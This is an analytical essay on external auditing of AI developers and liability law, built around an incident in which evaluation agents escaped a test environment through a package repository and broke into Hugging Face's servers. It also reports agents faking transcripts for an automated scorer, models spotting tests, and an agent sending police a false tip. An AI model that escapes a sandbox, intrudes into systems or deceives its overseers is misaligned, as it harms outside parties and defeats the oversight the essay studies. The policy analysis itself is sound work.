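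Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, and developers have seen models remark that a situation looked like a test. A model that behaved well only under observation would pass its evaluations. It would help for an inspector to compare evaluation results with records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Awareness of being assessed does not always improve behaviour, though. OpenAI's agents tried to fake their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them.

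When an inspector gets access also matters. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, but not throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models for a living and wants deeper access, but the point is hard to dispute here because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the attack.

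### Inspecting the company rather than the model

A law that applies only to particular models may give an inspector no reason to look at a package repository. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company itself. The law would apply, for example, to any developer that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research. It could then cover all the company's risky activities, including how it guards its secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders.

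They mainly criticise the kind of training-compute threshold that the European and American laws use. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding because it used more computing power on each answer. It would almost certainly have fallen below the usual threshold. The calculations are also hard to count, because legislators would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate training data or to repeat a failed stage of training.

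A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. But it would cover a heavily funded developer with nothing yet to sell, which could escape the main duties in the American state laws because those duties also depend on revenue.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early trial of company-level review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, to assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR needed their approval for what it disclosed.

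### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn that an auditor can be right about one part of it and wrong about the overall risk. She might approve the public model while a riskier one runs internally, or approve several components that are dangerous in combination. The second mistake is how the problem of many hands would arise in an audit. To avoid it, she has to examine the company's models, computing hardware and governance, including how clearly it allocates responsibility.

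Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Cost | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, some documents, a few key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models |
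| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

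An auditor working at level 1 would largely have to accept the developer's statement that its tests were isolated. At level 2 she could check a sample of tests, but would find the flaw in the repository only if her sample and methods covered it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced; they did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but they openly describe what the lower-level audits would miss.

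### Licensed private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A developer that chose to take part and met its certifying body's standard of care would gain protection from claims over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. California's SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement.

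Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers might then choose the least demanding body. Ball proposes safeguards against this. The government would also oversee the bodies, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient one.

The reward also fits some risks better than others. Protection from claims about customers' misuse would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own test. A licensed body could still require inspections of test environments, but the developer would be accepting them in return for protection against a different kind of claim.

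### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn from a short visit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

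OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The first 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could have given a distorted picture. OpenAI later supplied a much broader set. To see how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

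The three investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected them.

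OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreed questions covered the agents and the test, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would help. The Decoder reports that METR said a full investigation, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

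The investigators therefore saw a lot of evidence about results, much less about controls and almost none about decisions. Their report explains in detail why agents joined the attack, but a court or regulator can't use it to determine whether a manager should have stopped the test.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this concern because it would not need an invitation.

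### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first such evaluator. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

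OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Sam Altman promised, because each organisation gets only the access its assessment needs.

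Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that her team ignored the isolation rule, Apollo would have to find proof in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

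Staff must also feel free to talk to inspectors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, an evaluator would learn more if the company told its staff in writing what they may discuss.

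### Objections to outside auditing

An auditor who depends on the company's money has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

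Brundage and colleagues argue that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still want to be hired again. They suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. They also cite evidence that financial auditors do better work when the lead auditor must sign the findings, which is an argument for a personal duty on the auditor.

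An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, payment may not explain the whole effect. An AI regulator could make all the same changes by assigning auditors at random, paying them from fees charged to developers and rechecking some of their work.

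There are also too few qualified people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics to work part-time, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. Many security firms can already test whether a network is isolated, but few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

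Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Banks and companies negotiating mergers already manage similar risks. They have outsiders work on monitored computers or on the premises, and let only a few of them see the most sensitive material. The auditor can give the full report to the board and confirm that a shorter public version is fair. An inspector checking isolation needs network diagrams and logs, but not a copy of the model's weights, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse the inspection.

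Standards for auditing AI may be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals fixed, letting auditors change their methods, and withdrawing a favourable conclusion when the facts behind it change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. The rule that test agents must not reach outsiders could last for years, but the way of checking it would have to change sooner, because an inspector who now tests only package repositories may miss a different route used by the next model.

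## Who answers when an AI agent acts without any employee's instruction?

Even if an inspector can show how an AI agent escaped from a test, a court still has to decide whose act the escape was. Workplace, banking and aviation law developed around harm that people caused, sometimes with machines that did roughly what their operators made them do. At an AI developer, an agent may choose the harmful act itself, and AI may also have written much of the system that failed to stop it.

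An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Punishing it would probably achieve little anyway. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down, but that it has no career or liberty to lose when it chooses an action. A developer could try to build an agent with a stake in its own future, but such an agent might hide its defects or resist being shut down. The penalty therefore has to fall on a company or a human being, but it is difficult to find a legal basis for it.

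### Where attribution breaks

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, but no employee told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a company can't claim that its software acted independently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving a wrong answer about fares. The tribunal could find that the airline had been careless about what it told customers, but where the law requires a guilty intention, treating software as an instrument doesn't supply one if the user had none.

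This matters most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act also penalises people who intentionally break into a computer and then damage it, even if they cause the damage recklessly or accidentally.

The agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and took private code. If a person had done this, prosecutors could probably have proved the central offence. They would struggle to prove intent against OpenAI, because its staff meant the agents to attack targets inside the test, not another company. Combining different employees' knowledge, as the court allowed in *Bank of New England*, would not help much, because their combined knowledge does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers. Courts also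 treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, but the on-call staff who misjudged an alert on June 27 do not seem to have done that.

A victim can sue under the CFAA for losses of at least $5,000 but must prove the same intentional access. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's equivalent law, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Dickinson Wright says the California law also generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

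Ordinary negligence law is more promising. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. According to the paper, the company might well be liable for containing the worm carelessly. Hugging Face could make a similar argument, but courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and many of its losses may be of that kind.

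The victim also has to want to sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller company.

### Treating the agent as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would abandon the rule that a company can act only through people. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he argues that if a company controls software and benefits from it, the software's conduct should count as the company's, on much the same grounds as an employee's does. Companies now use software for work that employees used to do, and without such a rule they could reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

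OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and wanted the test results, so the break-in would count as OpenAI's own act. Its lawyers might reply that agents that cheat aren't serving OpenAI, because cheating spoils the test. Courts often reject that kind of argument when a human employee uses forbidden methods to do an assigned task.

Prosecutors would still need to prove a guilty state of mind. According to Slabe, Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe thinks such a pattern may be hard to prove, but the Hugging Face attack is one of the easier cases because hundreds of agents took part and OpenAI kept many records of their reasoning. Prosecutors would have much less evidence of a pattern if a single agent had carried out a single intrusion.

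Slabe also objects that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt. A developer with two independent barriers and staff watching all night would be as guilty as one with neither if the same agent escaped from both companies. This is already true of companies whose employees commit federal crimes, but a company can at least tell its employees what the law is and expect most of them to obey.

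### Making the developer prove its precautions

Slabe proposes a new offence, modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Using a model only inside the company would count as deployment. The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

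Slabe requires only harm, not an underlying fraud as the British offence does, so prosecutors would not have to show that an agent's behaviour meets a definition of fraud written for people.

OpenAI developed the agents' models and used them internally, which satisfies the second element. The first depends on the threshold, for which Slabe suggests no figure. If legislators adopted California's $1 billion threshold, the attack would fall far below it. With a much lower threshold, OpenAI would have to justify letting agents use a package repository with internet access and continuing the evaluation after the June 27 alert, which would probably be difficult. No employee would be guilty, because the offence applies only to the company.

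Some misconduct would fall below almost any threshold. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Slabe wants a criminal offence because damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the company. A court could also order a convicted developer to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision. He expects few convictions but hopes the threat of conviction would change how developers behave.

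His claim that a responsible developer would have little to worry about seems too optimistic while experts disagree about which precautions are reasonable. A careful developer would still have to defend its choices after an accident, when the right precaution looks obvious. The burden could be heavier for open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. Releasing a model counts as deploying it, so they might have to prove that they took reasonable precautions against what strangers later did with it. Limiting the offence to large organisations, as Britain does for fraud, would spare small open-source developers, but would also excuse a small company that released something dangerous.

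### Judging the organisation directly

Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, thinks the law needs less change than this. He finds that courts in AI cases have mostly examined how the company behaved rather than whether the software itself did wrong. But he accepts that agents, procedures and people may together cause harm that nobody can trace to one person's fault. He would therefore base liability on the company's own duties and judge it by what a competent organisation would have done. A court could then hold the company liable without finding an employee at fault or treating the agent as a person.

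In the Hugging Face case, a court would ask whether a competent developer would have noticed the route through the package repository, and whether it would have made sure that the staff who repaired the July outage knew what another team had seen in May. OpenAI could be liable even if every employee had acted reasonably. Britain's workplace safety law already takes this approach, but it puts the burden of proof on the employer. Without a similar rule, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's organisation was inadequate, largely from OpenAI's own records.

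Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor whose argument The ALI Adviser summarises, would make this easier. If a model harms someone by doing something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft, he would let the case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He would also allow claims for financial losses in these cases. Both changes would help Hugging Face. But he shares Arlen and Kraakman's worry that liability can discourage companies from looking for and disclosing problems, and he thinks no change to negligence law can solve this. He therefore wants government or independent experts to do some of the investigation.

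Petrin expects liability to affect directors too. If a company loses a case about harm from AI, its board has had a warning and must pay closer attention. A director who ignored the warning could face a claim for breaching her duties to the company. After July 2026, OpenAI's directors could hardly argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the CFAA itself. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes one standard for developers and another for operators, who run the agents:

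- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss".

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either of them from committing hacking offences.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It knew that its agents could hack, because the test measured how well they did it. Its liability as a developer would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Slabe's offence raises a similar question, except that the prosecution would normally have to prove its case.

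The operator's standard is less clear. MeriTalk's wording requires the agent itself to be reckless, so a court would have to find a state of mind in software. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley describing users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under his wording, prosecutors would ask whether somebody at OpenAI had consciously ignored a serious risk. The on-call staff in June thought the alert was minor, so they probably would not have been reckless.

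Murphy says the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. Prosecutors would probably have to connect an executive personally with the missing safeguards, unless the bill made executives liable because of their position, as American food law does. An engineer who starts an agent might also count as an operator, depending on how the bill defines that term.

"Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, a low bar for a crime that could carry a prison sentence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event warned against assuming criminal intent just because a developer's agent broke the law. They also thought liability would be harder to establish when several people had modified an open-source model.

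An open-source developer has reason to know that a capable model can hack and that some users will remove its safeguards. If courts required safeguards that survive modification, publishing such a model might become too risky. But if they assessed only the version originally released, a developer could comply by adding safeguards it expected users to remove within a day.

Companies may try to use contracts to shift liability. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but it does not bind an outsider whose systems the agent damages, and it would not protect the provider from prosecution.

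### Paying regardless of fault

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes applying strict liability to frontier AI development, as courts already do to people who keep wild animals. He argues that frontier development remains dangerous even with reasonable care, and that courts are poorly placed to judge which further precautions a developer should have taken. If the developer pays for all the harm, it has a reason to find those precautions itself.

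OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face compensation without any dispute over the June alert, provided the rule covered damage to computer systems and repair costs. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the strict-liability list and usually do not apply the rule to dangerous objects after they leave the maker's control. OpenAI was still running the agents on its own computers, so the rule fits this case better than one involving a downloaded model.

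Compensation for an attack that injured nobody may be small, even if the attack revealed a much larger danger. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Suppose a test creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. No developer could pay for that disaster. If the same test has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, a $10 billion award after that accident would make the developer's expected payment $100 million, which would give it a reason to take precautions against the disaster as well.

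A jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and limit how far those damages can exceed the actual loss.

Slabe supports strict liability for compensation but not for serious crimes, because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. He also argues that AI has much broader benefits than most activities subject to strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, so discouraging it would do society more harm. A careful developer would still have to pay compensation under strict liability, but for fewer accidents.

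Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. A company that gives its model away may earn too little from it to cover the damage that others do with it. The panel Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance like the American scheme for nuclear power. Insurance could help smaller developers survive a large claim, but insurers would find it hard to price with so few past accidents.

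### When AI writes the code

Each of these proposals could hold the company responsible without finding an employee at fault. Personal duties are harder to adapt, because engineers increasingly approve code they did not write. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and does not show who decided what the code should do.

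Engineers may not have time to review all this code. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, and agents give her 6,000 lines to approve each day. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. If she spent an entire eight-hour day on review, she would get through 40% of them.

AI can also make the code harder to review. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply but temporarily after adoption, while code complexity and warnings from automated checks rose and stayed higher. Newer tools may do better, and results from volunteers' projects may not apply to a frontier developer's code.

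Supervising agents while they run has the same problem. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

Suppose that, in the invented case of the forgotten network connection, an agent wrote the script that prepares the test environment, and the script left the connection open. The engineer approved it without reading it, along with 50 other changes that day. A prosecutor could call her careless. But if her employer expected 50 approvals a day, she could have met a duty to read everything only by refusing most of her work.

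### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall. Elish thinks the attention to their mistakes obscured how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

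A later accident shows how the law can concentrate blame in this way. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The person at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

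Vasquez bore some blame because her job was to watch the road and she could have done it. But an engineer who has to watch hundreds of agents may be unable to do so. A law that held the engineer responsible for everything the agents did could blame her for harm she had no way to prevent, and would let her employer meet its duty by hiring someone to take the blame.

### What a sign-off would need

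A signature should carry legal weight only if the signer could have found the problem and stopped it. Like an engineer's seal, it should therefore cover a narrow claim that the signer can check, such as that the environment has no route to the internet, including through the package repository.

She also needs evidence that does not come from the agent whose work she is approving. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. A second copy of the same model might miss the same flaw, so a separate tool that the agent can't alter should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. DeBardeleben would match the strength of the controls to what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. A correction to a help page might need no signature, which would leave the engineer more time for the sandbox.

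The company must give the engineer the time she needs for her checks and let her refuse without losing pay. The record should include what she checked, whose assurances she relied on and who set the deadline. An investigator could then see whether the failure was hers or began with a manager who gave her ten minutes for a two-hour check.

A company can test how well its reviewers catch faults by secretly planting harmless ones in the code they review. If reviewers find 18 out of 20, it is reasonable to ask why one of them missed an obvious flaw. If they find only three, the company knows that their approval offers little protection, and a manager who keeps relying on it is more responsible for a missed flaw than the engineer who approved the code.
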